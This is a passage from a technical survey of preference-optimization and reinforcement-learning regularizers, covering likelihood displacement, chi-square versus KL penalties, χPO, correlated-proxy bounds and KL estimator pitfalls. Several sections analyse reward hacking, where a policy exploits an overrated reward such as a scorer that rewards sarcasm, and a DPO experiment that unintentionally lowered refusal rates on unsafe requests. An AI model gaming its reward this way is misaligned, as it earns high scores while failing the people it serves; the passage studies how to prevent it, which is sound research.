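As a two-dimensional example, let the first coordinate measure negative meaning and the second emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). The direction No − Never is (−0.2, −1), which points slightly toward positive meaning. Moving h by five times this vector changes the scores by −1 for "No", −6.2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". If the three words start at 85%, 5% and 10%, they end at 53.5%, 0.02% and 46.5%. "No" is now far more likely relative to "Never", but the probability of "Yes" has also risen to almost half. Real training also changes the token vectors, which this example holds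 fixed.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES:

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

where H₊ and H₋ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and rejected responses. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. Pairs with high scores made the preferred responses less likely, while pairs with low scores made them more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

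*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a larger role to interactions between examples. In its experiments, a single update raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one, but combined updates also affected similar responses and could lower the probability of preferred ones. Displacement also occurred in Razin and colleagues' one-prompt experiments, so it does not require such interactions, though they may make it worse.

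### A refusal experiment that backfired

Razin and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model itself and labeled refusals as preferred over answers that complied. A reward model broke ties. Both models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals.

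DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops were similar on requests outside the training data. Helpfulness training can't explain them, since refusal was the only goal.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell when more pairs were kept. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented the drop but improved refusal rates less. Training only on pairs of two refusals caused the failure, as did training only on pairs of two harmful answers.

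This is strong evidence that preference training can restore the behavior it is meant to suppress, but it does not show how often that happens. Razin and colleagues note that direct preference methods have often worked well and that displacement may usually be harmless in general instruction-following.

Song and colleagues even describe cases where both responses in a pair should become less likely. Suppose the data compare a curt reply with a civil one and never include a warm apology. A model that learns to favor courtesy should move probability from both replies to the apology. In their simulation with 100 responses that shared features, DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was absent from the data, while the probability of the preferred responses fell. When the responses shared no features, DPO still raised the probability of responses outside the data, but regardless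 of their quality. *Differential Information* (2025) also links displacement to learning complex preferences, which appears crucial for general instruction-following.

### Whether another divergence helps

Changing the divergence does not solve the coverage problem. Pipano and colleagues prove that any f-DPO loss is also the correct loss for a regularizer that counts only the responses in the dataset. Fitting the loss therefore cannot ensure that the policy stays near the reference model on other responses.

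The divergence does determine how the loss responds when both listed responses decline. Suppose the rejected response's ratio is always one tenth of the preferred one's, and both then fall by a further factor of ten. A larger margin means a lower loss:

| f-DPO regularizer | Margin/β at ratios 1 and 0.1 | Margin/β at ratios 0.1 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.85 | 1.11 |
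| Forward KL | 9 | 90 |
| Chi-square plus KL | 3.20 | 2.39 |
| SquaredPO | 23 | 437 |

Forward KL is a poor remedy for displacement because its loss falls when the preferred and rejected responses both become less probable. Only the mixture of chi-square and KL resists this joint decline, and its resistance weakens once both probabilities are small relative to the reference model's.

Pipano and colleagues nevertheless found less displacement with SquaredPO than with DPO, although preferred responses still lost probability on average. Of the preferred responses that fell during the first pass, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The chi-square mixture also withstood overtraining far better than DPO, winning 48.3% of comparisons with the untrained model after four passes.

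Part of SquaredPO's advantage probably comes from the fact that it stops suppressing the rejected response sooner than DPO does. At the paper's β of 0.01, when the preferred response is unchanged and the rejected one is at a hundredth of its reference probability, the SquaredPO loss is 0.01, close to its minimum, while the DPO loss is still 0.67. Comparing the two methods at equal suppression would show how much of the advantage remains.

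The theoretical criterion also cannot determine which losses cause displacement. It requires f to have its minimum at u = 1 or above, which rules out DPO's u log u, whose minimum is at u = 0.37. But u log u − u + 1 defines the same divergence and gives exactly the same DPO loss, and it meets the criterion because its minimum is at u = 1.

### Whose responses to train on

In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still described displacement as a critical issue for direct preference methods. The evidence is stronger for changing the training data than for changing the divergence, although using on-policy data (sampled from the current policy) is not sufficient by itself.

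On-policy training helps with suppression mainly because it targets responses the model itself produces. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) found that when the training pairs came from elsewhere, the false statements a model was most likely to make about images could remain its most likely outputs. On-policy pairs suppressed these statements directly. They also weaken squeezing, because the model was already likely to give the rejected response. A theoretical paper, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), adds that with large enough batches, each update improves the coverage of the next round of data.

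Reinforcement learning samples from the policy throughout training, but some squeezing still occurs. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that penalizing a wrong token favors the most likely alternatives, and *SPS* (2026) argues that this narrows the range of solutions a model explores.

The refusal experiment used on-policy pairs and still failed, because most of the pairs contained two similar responses. The benefit of on-policy data also varies between models. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM Alignment?* (2026) found on-policy data three times as effective as a fixed dataset for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. It suggests that models need diverse data early in alignment and high-quality data later.

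The most promising pairs for suppressing a behavior combine an unwanted response sampled from the current policy with a clearly different preferred response. If the model already refuses nearly every time, a developer should sample until it fails to refuse, or discard the prompt, rather than rank two refusals. A KL penalty on fresh samples can limit large shifts in probability toward responses that no pair includes.

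## Unwanted outputs that the reward overrates

In the examples so far, the scorer has rated unwanted replies below refunds. A scorer can also mistakenly rate an unwanted reply above everything else. Training then promotes the behavior it was meant to remove, and better optimization makes the result worse. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a higher score while doing worse at what people want.

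### A rare reply with the top score

Suppose the shop's reward model was trained on comparisons that contained almost no sarcasm, and it wrongly scores sarcastic politeness as unusual warmth. It gives sarcasm a reward of 2, while refunds and replacements still get 1 and open insults 0. The table shows how often the optimal policy is sarcastic in three cases. In the first column, the reference model is sarcastic 1% of the time and β = 0.25. In the second, β is the same, but the reference model is sarcastic one time in a million. In the third, the reference model is again sarcastic 1% of the time, and β is the value that would give a total leak rate of 0.1% if the reward model had correctly given sarcasm 0.

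| Regularizer | Sarcasm at β = 0.25 | Same β, one in a million in the reference | β tuned for 0.1% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 76% | 76% | 99% |
| α = ½ | 79% | 77% | 99% |
| Reverse KL | 38% | 0.006% | 55% |
| Chi-square | 5.1% | 0.0005% | 2.2% |
| Chi-square plus KL | 3.8% | 0.0004% | 5.3% |

Under reverse KL at β = 0.25, open insults fall from 9% to 0.1%, so a tester who counted only open insults would call the training a success.

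The differences arise because r − β · f′(u) must be the same for every reply that keeps some probability. Sarcasm scores 1 more than a refund, so its f′ must be higher by 1/β = 4. Under reverse KL, f′ is a logarithm, so a difference of 4 multiplies the odds of sarcasm relative to refunds by e⁴ ≈ 55. Under chi-square, the ratio u is higher by 4, with refunds ending at 1.05 times their reference probability and sarcasm at 5.05 times.

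Forward KL has f′(u) = −1/u, which is always negative, so a difference of 4 requires the refunds' f′ to be −4 or below. This means refunds fall to a quarter of their reference probability or less. Replacements have the same reward, so they shrink by the same factor. Nearly all the freed probability goes to sarcasm, however rare it was, so the first two entries for forward KL match.

If rewards span a range R, the ratio of an output's probability after training to its probability under the reference model cannot exceed e^(R/β) under reverse KL or 1 + R/β under chi-square. Forward KL has no such limit. Huang and colleagues prove that the chi-square limit also holds, up to a constant factor, when KL is added to chi-square. With R = 2 and β = 0.25, the limits are about 2,981 for reverse KL and 9 for chi-square. At β = 0.05, they are about 2 × 10¹⁷ and 41.

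The last column is the fairest comparison, because developers usually tune β while watching the bad behavior they already know about. Chi-square reaches the 0.1% leak rate at a much larger β than either KL does, so the mistaken score has less influence. The mixture of chi-square and KL does better than chi-square alone only at equal β, where its two penalties add up.

### Why chi-square tracks reward errors

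Chi-square has a more general connection to reward mistakes. A reward model learns from outputs of the reference model, so its accuracy is known only there. The policy's average reward error equals the reference model's average of u times the error, where u = π/π_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it follows that

average error under the policy ≤ √C × (root-mean-square error under the reference model)

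where C is the average of u over the policy's own outputs. C is called the coverage coefficient. It equals 1 plus twice the chi-square divergence, so a policy identical to the reference model has C = 1.

In the first column of the table, the reward is wrong by 2 on 1% of the reference model's replies, a root-mean-square error of 0.2. The reverse KL policy has C = 14.7, which limits its average error to at most 0.77, and its actual average error is 0.75. The chi-square policy has C = 1.26, which limits its average error to at most 0.22, and its actual average error is 0.10.

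KL gives no comparable protection, because it can stay small while C becomes large. Raising an output's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand barely changes reverse KL but adds about 1,000 to C.

### χPO and its guarantee

The chi-square variant of DPO from Huang and colleagues is called χPO. It replaces log u in the DPO loss with the link function u + log u:

loss = −log σ(clip[β · (u_w + log u_w) − β · (u_l + log u_l)])

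The clip keeps the margin between −2R and 2R. The u term comes from the chi-square penalty and limits large ratios. The log u term comes from the added KL penalty, which keeps every probability above zero, as the derivation of the loss requires.

If the learned reward has root-mean-square error ε on the reference model's outputs, it can overstate a policy's value by at most about √C · ε. The regularizer subtracts about β · C/2 from that policy's objective. The difference, √C · ε − β · C/2, is at most ε²/(2β) for every policy, however large its C. The guarantee holds because the penalty grows faster with C than the possible error does.

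The penalty also lowers the score of good policies, by about β · C*/2 for a comparison policy with coverage C*. A large β therefore makes training too cautious, while a small β lets the policy exploit errors in the reward. With β near ε/√C*, the learned policy falls short of the comparison policy by on the order of √C* · ε. Since ε shrinks as one over the square root of the number of labeled pairs, halving the shortfall takes about four times as many pairs.

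χPO's guarantee depends on coverage only through C*, whereas DPO's requires good coverage of every policy the model could represent. χPO can compete with any policy that the reference model covers well. The reference model itself has C = 1, so the result should not be much worse than the starting point.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- People's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and R.
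- Both responses in each pair are independent samples from the reference model.
- The policy class includes the exact optimum of the regularized objective.
- The reward differences implied by any policy in the class stay within a fixed bound.

The error bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 at R = 5. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the Bradley–Terry model and note that earlier guarantees contain it too. The best β depends on C*, which a developer usually does not know. Huang and colleagues offer a default β that is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, but with it the shortfall grows with C* instead of √C*.

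If preferences can be circular (a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a), no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind. Huang and colleagues construct two problems that no method can distinguish using the data, so every method does badly on at least one of them, however much data it has. An iterative version of χPO, which compares responses with those of the current policy, has a guarantee under a stronger coverage condition.

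The paper's main example resembles the sarcastic shop. One ordinary answer has reference probability 1/2 and reward 1/2. An excellent answer with reward 1 and a terrible answer with reward 0 each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of labeled pairs. The remaining answers also have reward 0. With n = 10,000, the chance that neither rare answer appears in the data is about 14%. The learned reward may then be 1 for the terrible answer and 0 for the excellent one.

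At β = 0.05, the reverse KL optimum assigns 69% to the terrible answer and cuts the ordinary one from 50% to 31%. The ordinary answer appeared in the data, so an overrated answer outside the data can also cause likelihood displacement. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.01, the χPO optimum assigns only 0.24% to the terrible answer and nearly all the rest to the ordinary one. Reverse KL would also do well here at β ≈ 0.11, but Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate case in which DPO fails at every β.

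### Summarization results

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries with baseline summaries. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
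| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The best results of χPO and DPO differ by well under the standard errors of one to two points. χPO's advantage is that it is less sensitive to bad settings. Setting β ten times too small would ruin a DPO model but lower a χPO model's score by only a few points.

Part of that tolerance comes from comparing the methods at equal β, where χPO stays much closer to the reference model. The experiment also measured only summary quality, so it does not show how often unwanted outputs that the reward overrates would appear.

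### Correlated proxies

A developer rarely knows which outputs a reward overrates, but may know roughly how well it agrees with human judgment. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base a guarantee on that agreement. They call the reward used in training a proxy and assume that it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward on the reference model's outputs. Reward hacking then has a precise definition: optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference model's. Their bound is

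true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²)(C − 1)))

where each gain is the policy's average reward minus the reference model's, and each σ is a standard deviation under the reference model.

In the shop example, let the true reward be 1 for refunds and replacements and 0 for both kinds of insult. The flawed scorer still correlates with it at 0.78 because sarcasm is rare. For the chi-square policy at β = 0.25, the bound gives a true gain of at least 0.043, and the actual gain is 0.049. For the reverse KL policy, the bound gives a loss of at most 0.31, and the actual loss is 0.28. A developer who knew ρ and σ_true could have calculated both limits without knowing that sarcasm was the problem.

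Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective, the proxy reward minus σ_proxy · √(1 − ρ²) · √(C − 1). The penalty weakens as the proxy improves. In their language-model experiment, a small reward model provided the proxy reward and a larger one provided the true reward. The reference model's true reward was 16.37. Training without regularization lowered this to 9.16, while reverse KL raised it to 16.81 and chi-square to 16.94, each at its best setting. The difference between the two regularizers is smaller than the spread of the reverse KL runs (0.27), though chi-square varied less between runs (0.07).

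For agents that take many steps, what the penalty compared mattered more than which divergence it used. In a simulation of insulin dosing, neither divergence beat the reference policy's score of −72.6 (in thousands) when the penalty compared the policies' choices in each situation. When the penalty compared the situations the policies reached and the actions they took there, the score rose to −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-square. A small change in dosing can lead to very different glucose levels over time, and a penalty on individual choices largely misses this. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent.

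Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy to do well on the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation to the proxy. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, their objective replaces C − 1 with C − 1 − g². Policy changes that follow the proxy are therefore penalized less than changes unrelated to it. In the shop example, their bound on the chi-square policy's true gain is 0.049, which equals the actual gain. In several simulated environments, their method had better worst-case results than that of Laidlaw and colleagues.

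Both guarantees depend on a correlation over the reference model's outputs, which gives no information about outputs that model never produces. Liu and colleagues point out that the true reward of those outputs could be arbitrarily low. A language model gives every string some probability, but a correlation measured on a thousand samples will still almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million reply.

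### Errors without an upper limit

The sarcasm score was wrong by 2, but some scoring systems could make far larger errors. For example, a bug in an automatic measure could award millions of points. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that reverse KL can fail completely when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a reward exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero. If the extreme scores come from errors, that policy is no more useful than the reference model.

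The construction makes extremely high scores slightly more common. Suppose a reference output scores above t with probability t⁻³, and a policy's outputs score above one million 1 time in 100,000. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, but the reverse KL is only about 0.0003. If the reference had an exponential tail, with probability e^(−t) instead of t⁻³, the same change would give a KL of about 10.

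Chi-square does much better here. The policy with the t⁻³ tail has C of about 10⁸, so its chi-square divergence is about 50 million. A policy's gain in average reward is at most σ · √(C − 1), where σ is the reward's standard deviation under the reference model, so limiting chi-square limits the gain whenever σ is finite. With still heavier tails, σ is infinite and chi-square fails too.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they tested. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have resulted in a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They prove that light-tailed errors are harmless in the limit of weak regularization if the errors are independent of true quality and quality is unbounded above, but they doubt that the errors are independent in practice.

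A bounded reward prevents the extreme failure but not ordinary overrating. In the shop example, no score exceeds 2, yet 38% of replies are still sarcastic under reverse KL.

### Improving the feedback as well

The regularizer limits the damage from a wrong reward, and better feedback can reduce the error itself. Preference labels record which response won but not by how much. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a rating gap, an estimate of how much better the preferred response is. Its method, RDPO, subtracts (β/β₁) times this gap from the DPO margin inside the loss, so a smaller β₁ gives the ratings more weight.

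If β₁ is set correctly, the guarantee depends on the ratings or the preferences, whichever are more accurate. RDPO had the best win rate in three of six comparisons with other methods, across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When Viano and colleagues swapped the ratings in up to 30% of pairs, performance dropped quickly at β₁ = 1/40 but hardly changed at β₁ = 1/10.

RDPO still uses reverse KL, so it can greatly amplify a mistake that the ratings share. Its optimal policy includes a factor of exp(rating/β₁) for each response. At β₁ = 1/10, overrating a response by one point multiplies its probability by about 22,000 before normalization.

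Wrong labels can also cause the reward to overrate unwanted outputs. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2025) keeps χPO's link function but replaces the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. This limits the influence of a single wrong label. If the policy gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.001, the logarithmic loss is 6.9, while the squared loss is just under 1.

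If an adversary controls a fraction q of the labels, the bound on the shortfall includes a term proportional to √q, which more data does not remove. The method also handles labels that annotators randomly flip to protect their privacy. At a common privacy level (ε = 1), they flip about 27% of labels, and the part of the bound that shrinks with more data grows by a factor of about 2.2. Corruption after the flipping is worse than corruption before it, because the correction for flipped labels also magnifies the corrupted ones. These results are mainly theoretical, and the version that protects whole examples requires too much computation to be practical.

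A third approach combines a learned reward with human preferences. Besides the preference losses described earlier, Haldar, Mei and colleagues propose f-GRPO, which samples several responses to a prompt and separates those with above-average rewards from those below average. It uses an f-divergence between the two groups as its training signal. Their hybrid, f-HAL, adds the same kind of loss on human-labeled pairs. The table sets the SALAD attack success rates given earlier for the preference losses beside those of the two new methods, all for the 7-billion-parameter model:

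| Divergence between better and worse responses | Preferences only | f-HAL, equal weights | f-GRPO, learned reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 16.2% | 14.7% | 17.0% |
| KL(worse \|\| better) | 8.8% | 4.8% | 35.5% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 54.0% | 48.8% | 58.1% |
| Total variation | 39.0% | 30.0% | 87.6% |
| KL(better \|\| worse) | 56.5% | 52.5% | 77.9% |

The hybrid has the lowest rate in every row. Training on the learned reward alone also hurt instruction-following, scoring 42% to 50%, compared with 51% to 56% for the hybrid. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, however, preferences alone gave slightly better overall results than the hybrid.

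The theory of f-GRPO shows why the human pairs matter. Haldar and colleagues prove that, for suitable versions of the loss, repeated training converges to the responses with the highest reward. They present this as an advantage over GRPO, which it is when a program can check the answers. But with the shop's flawed scorer, this convergence would produce a model that is always sarcastic. Like the earlier results, the results in the table do not rank regularizers, because every method listed uses reverse KL as its regularizer.

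### Where chi-square falls short

Chi-square restrains rare good outputs as much as rare bad ones. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a reliable checker scores correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0. At β = 0.05, the reverse KL optimum is correct almost every time, while the chi-square optimum is correct 2.1% of the time. Reaching 50% under chi-square requires β ≈ 0.002. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the worry that chi-square is too conservative and reply that it is cautious where the reward is uncertain. That is a good reason to use it with a learned reward, but a weak one when the checker is nearly always right.

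Long responses cause a numerical problem, because token ratios multiply. Making each of 200 tokens 5% more likely gives a ratio of about 17,000. DPO uses the logarithm of this number, which is 9.8, but χPO also uses the number itself. A few responses can then dominate an update or an estimate of C. Clipping removes the effect of the largest margins, but it also stops the model from learning from those pairs. Viano and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee for RDPO by adding a chi-square penalty, but found that the penalty can make training numerically unstable. The language-model runs of Laidlaw and colleagues show that this instability doesn't always occur.

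χPO's guarantee also weakens as responses get longer. C is always at least e^KL, and the summarization policies that Song and colleagues trained had reverse KLs of 27 or more. For a comparison policy that far from the reference model, C exceeds 10¹¹, so the guarantee would require an impossible number of labeled pairs. It is informative only for comparison policies much closer to the reference model.

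Finally, chi-square penalizes increases over the reference model's probabilities, so it does little to suppress an unwanted output that the reference model already produces often. Suppose the shop's reference model gives refunds 50% of the time, replacements 25%, sarcasm 20% and open insults 5%. If the scorer again gives sarcasm a 2, then at β = 0.25 sarcasm rises to 94% under reverse KL, 84% under chi-square and 58% under the mixture. The developer needs to correct the reward instead. This is easier when the unwanted output is common, because 100 samples from the reference model would include about 20 sarcastic replies for annotators to mark down.

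## Choosing the KL term in reinforcement learning

Most developers who use reinforcement learning on language models already include a KL penalty, so they usually need to choose only its direction and strength. Two papers presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026 give different advice. Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, attribute the loss of variety in models trained this way to reverse KL, and recommend forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that direction matters less than the rewards, the reference model's probabilities and the penalty's strength, β. They disagree less than they appear to, because GX-Chen and colleagues mainly analyze the optimum, while Li and colleagues measure what happens during training.

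### What each objective fits

Maximizing reward under a reverse KL penalty is, as Korbak and colleagues showed, a reverse KL fit to a fixed target:

average reward − β · KL(π || π_ref) = −β · KL(π || target) + β · log Z

Here Z is the target's normalizing constant, which does not depend on the policy.

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that a forward KL penalty has no such equivalent. Suppose the objective were a forward KL fit to some distribution h. Moving a little probability onto output y changes the objective at the rate r(y) + β · π_ref(y)/π(y) and improves the fit at the rate h(y)/π(y). The two rates can match, up to scale and a constant, only if h(y) includes a multiple of r(y) · π(y), so h changes whenever the policy does unless all rewards are equal.

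If no reward is negative, we can write this moving target as

h(y) = (β · π_ref(y) + r(y) · π(y)) / (β + average reward)

Each training step is a forward KL step toward a mixture of the reference model and the policy's own rewarded outputs. In the shop example with β = 0.25, the mixture starts with 33% replacements. If the policy has drifted to 97% refunds and 3% replacements, the mixture contains only 8.4% replacements at β = 0.25 and 3.3% at β = 0.01. A true forward KL fit to the filtered target would still move toward 33%. The penalty eventually restores replacements, because the optimum keeps them at half the rate of refunds, but its pull is very weak when β is small.

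### What decides which modes survive

At the reverse KL optimum, the log odds between two outputs equal their log odds under the reference model plus the reward gap divided by β. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the reward term multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³, which no realistic difference in reference probability between two short answers can offset.

By the same formula, two outputs become equally likely when β equals their reward gap divided by the log of their odds under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two modes, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0.75 but 6.7 times as likely under the reference model. The formula predicts a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy changed its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. In the shop example, sarcasm has an inflated reward of 2, against 1 for a refund, and is 60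 times less likely under the reference model. It becomes more likely than a refund once β falls below 0.244.

Under either KL, outputs with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model, so a correct but unusual answer stays unusual, however small β is. GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards and keeping the divergence. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a reward threshold for good responses and uses the good response in each batch with the highest reference probability as an anchor. Every other good response gets the anchor's reward plus β times the log of the ratio between the anchor's reference probability and its own. All good responses then have the same probability at the reverse KL optimum.

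In the two-level shop example at β = 0.25, MARA raises the reward for replacements from 1 to 1.17. Refunds and replacements each end up just under 50%, and the leak rate falls from 0.20% to 0.15%. But MARA can also boost an unwanted reply that passes the threshold. If the scorer mistakenly gives sarcasm a 1, ordinary reverse KL leaves it at about 1.1% of replies, whereas MARA's optimum raises it to a third, and would do so even if sarcasm had started at one in a million. MARA also equalizes individual strings, not kinds of reply, so a kind with a hundred acceptable wordings gets a hundred times the probability of a kind with one.

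### The "1 or 2" task

GX-Chen and colleagues ran a test on a real language model, asking Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They trained with a range of β values and random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs that learned the task collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still followed the format. This held for both directions of KL.

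The result supports MARA better than it supports the theory of the optimum. With equal rewards, the optimum should keep the starting model's odds between 1 and 2, so a preference for 1 should never become a preference for 2. Yet "usually" implies that some runs did end on 2. The collapse must come at least partly from training itself, which reinforces whichever answer happens to be sampled more often.

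MARA also did reasonably well on open-ended prompts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user conversations and used a separate reward model to score its answers to new prompts. The trained model scored 1.32 with GRPO, 1.45 with MARA and reverse KL, and 1.60 with MARA and forward KL, each with a standard error of about 0.1. The number of distinct kinds of answer among ten samples was 3.96, 4.14 and 4.62 respectively, with standard errors of about 0.25. Forward KL looks somewhat better here, though its margin over reverse KL is small relative to the noise.

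### The case for forward KL

Training on problems with checkable answers often leaves a model solving more problems on its first attempt but fewer when it gets many attempts. Li and colleagues address this with DPH-RL, which first samples eight answers per problem from the starting model. If nearly all are correct, it stores one correct answer and later trains the policy to keep that answer likely, using forward KL, Jensen–Shannon or an alpha-divergence. On the remaining problems, it applies ordinary reinforcement learning with no penalty.

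Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write database queries on the Bird benchmark, then tested on Bird, on Spider, a second query benchmark, and on mathematics. The mathematics column averages six tests with 8 to 64 attempts per problem. DAPO is a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty.

| Training | Bird, 1 attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 1 attempt | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, many attempts |
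|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| DAPO | 60.0% | 69.0% | 71.1% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Reverse KL on all problems | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.2 | 60.1% | 69.1% | 75.4% | 80.1% | 57.9% |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.5 | 60.8% | 69.8% | 75.2% | 82.5% | 56.6% |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.8 | 60.5% | 70.4% | 75.8% | 83.6% | 58.8% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
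| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

DPH-RL clearly retains more outside the training task. On Bird, the training task, reverse KL does about as well as forward KL, and every trained model does worse than the untrained one with 16 attempts. Compared with DAPO, reverse KL improves both query benchmarks at 16 attempts and hurts only mathematics, so it does not always speed up the loss of variety, contrary to what Li and colleagues claim.

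The reverse KL and forward KL rows differ in more than the direction of the divergence. The reverse KL baseline penalizes fresh samples on every problem, while DPH-RL uses stored correct answers on problems the model had already mastered. The DPH-RL rows from α = 0.2 to forward KL share the same design and penalty weight, so comparing them is a fairer test of the divergence. Forward KL scores 5.6 points higher than α = 0.2 on Spider and 3.1 points higher on mathematics. But α = 0.2, which is close to reverse KL, scores 9.4 points higher on mathematics than the reverse KL baseline, so most of that gain probably comes from the stored answers.

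Forward KL has a plausible advantage when training uses stored answers. If the policy has cut a stored token to a hundredth of its reference probability, the gradient pulling its log probability back up has size 1 under forward KL, compared with 0.18 under the α-divergence at α = 0.5 and 0.08 at α = 0.2. Under Jensen–Shannon it is only 0.02, though Li and colleagues gave that penalty twenty times the weight.

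In a second experiment they trained two models on mathematics. The table averages seven tests:

| Training | Llama, 1 attempt | Llama, many attempts | Qwen, 1 attempt | Qwen, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 55.1% | 22.3% | 65.4% |
| GRPO | 20.9% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 67.7% |
| Reverse KL | 20.1% | 49.6% | 40.6% | 68.0% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 21.3% | 54.4% | 41.4% | 70.4% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 22.1% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 70.7% |

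DPH-RL again keeps more of the many-attempt accuracy without losing single-attempt accuracy. The margins are less certain than they look because some of the tests are so small that solving one more problem on either AIME competition moves the average by half a point.

### When any fixed penalty fails

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (October 2026), Huang, Xu and Li reported a more severe failure that changing the penalty did not prevent. Late in training, accuracy on hard mathematics problems dropped abruptly in both Qwen and Phi models. The drop occurred with GRPO, with two variants of it, and with GRPO plus either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty. They attribute it to the policy concentrating on a single strategy, meaning a group of solutions that training tends to reinforce or suppress together.

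Their theorem on penalties is consistent with the results of GX-Chen and colleagues. If one strategy's reward exceeds the next best by enough relative to β, the optimum under a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty puts nearly all its probability on that strategy. The required gap varies considerably between divergences. For two strategies that start out equally likely, the better one reaches 99% probability when the reward gap is 1.8β under Jensen–Shannon, 4.6β under reverse KL and 49.5β under forward KL. The direction of the KL therefore matters at a fixed β, but not when β is very small. For example, if two such strategies are correct 95% and 90% of the time, and we count the reward gap as 0.05, then at β = 0.001 all three penalties leave the second strategy with less than 1% probability.

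Huang, Xu and Li instead prompt the model with several solution methods for each problem and add a term that keeps it from favoring one over the rest. Their approach beat the baselines by up to 13.4 percentage points on Qwen models and 11.5 on Phi models.

### When the code penalizes something else

A developer who chooses reverse KL can end up applying forward KL, or no penalty, because of how the training code estimates the KL. The code makes this estimate from sampled outputs, often with one of three formulas known as k1, k2 and k3. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that a formula can have the correct average value and still produce the wrong gradient.

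When the policy changes, the reverse KL changes because each output's log-ratio changes and so does how often the policy produces that output. If a program samples outputs, computes k1 on them and differentiates the result as a loss, the gradient includes only the change in the log-ratios. For k1, the gradient from that change averages to exactly zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to one.

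In the table, u = π/π_ref. The last column shows the penalty's average gradient with respect to the insult's softmax score when the reference model insults 10% of customers and the policy insults 1%. A negative gradient means that minimizing the penalty makes insults more likely again.

| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Average gradient as a loss | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | log u | reverse KL | zero | 0 |
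| k2 | ½(log u)² | near reverse KL if u is near 1 | that of reverse KL | −0.024 |
| k3 | log u + 1/u − 1 | reverse KL | that of forward KL | −0.090 |

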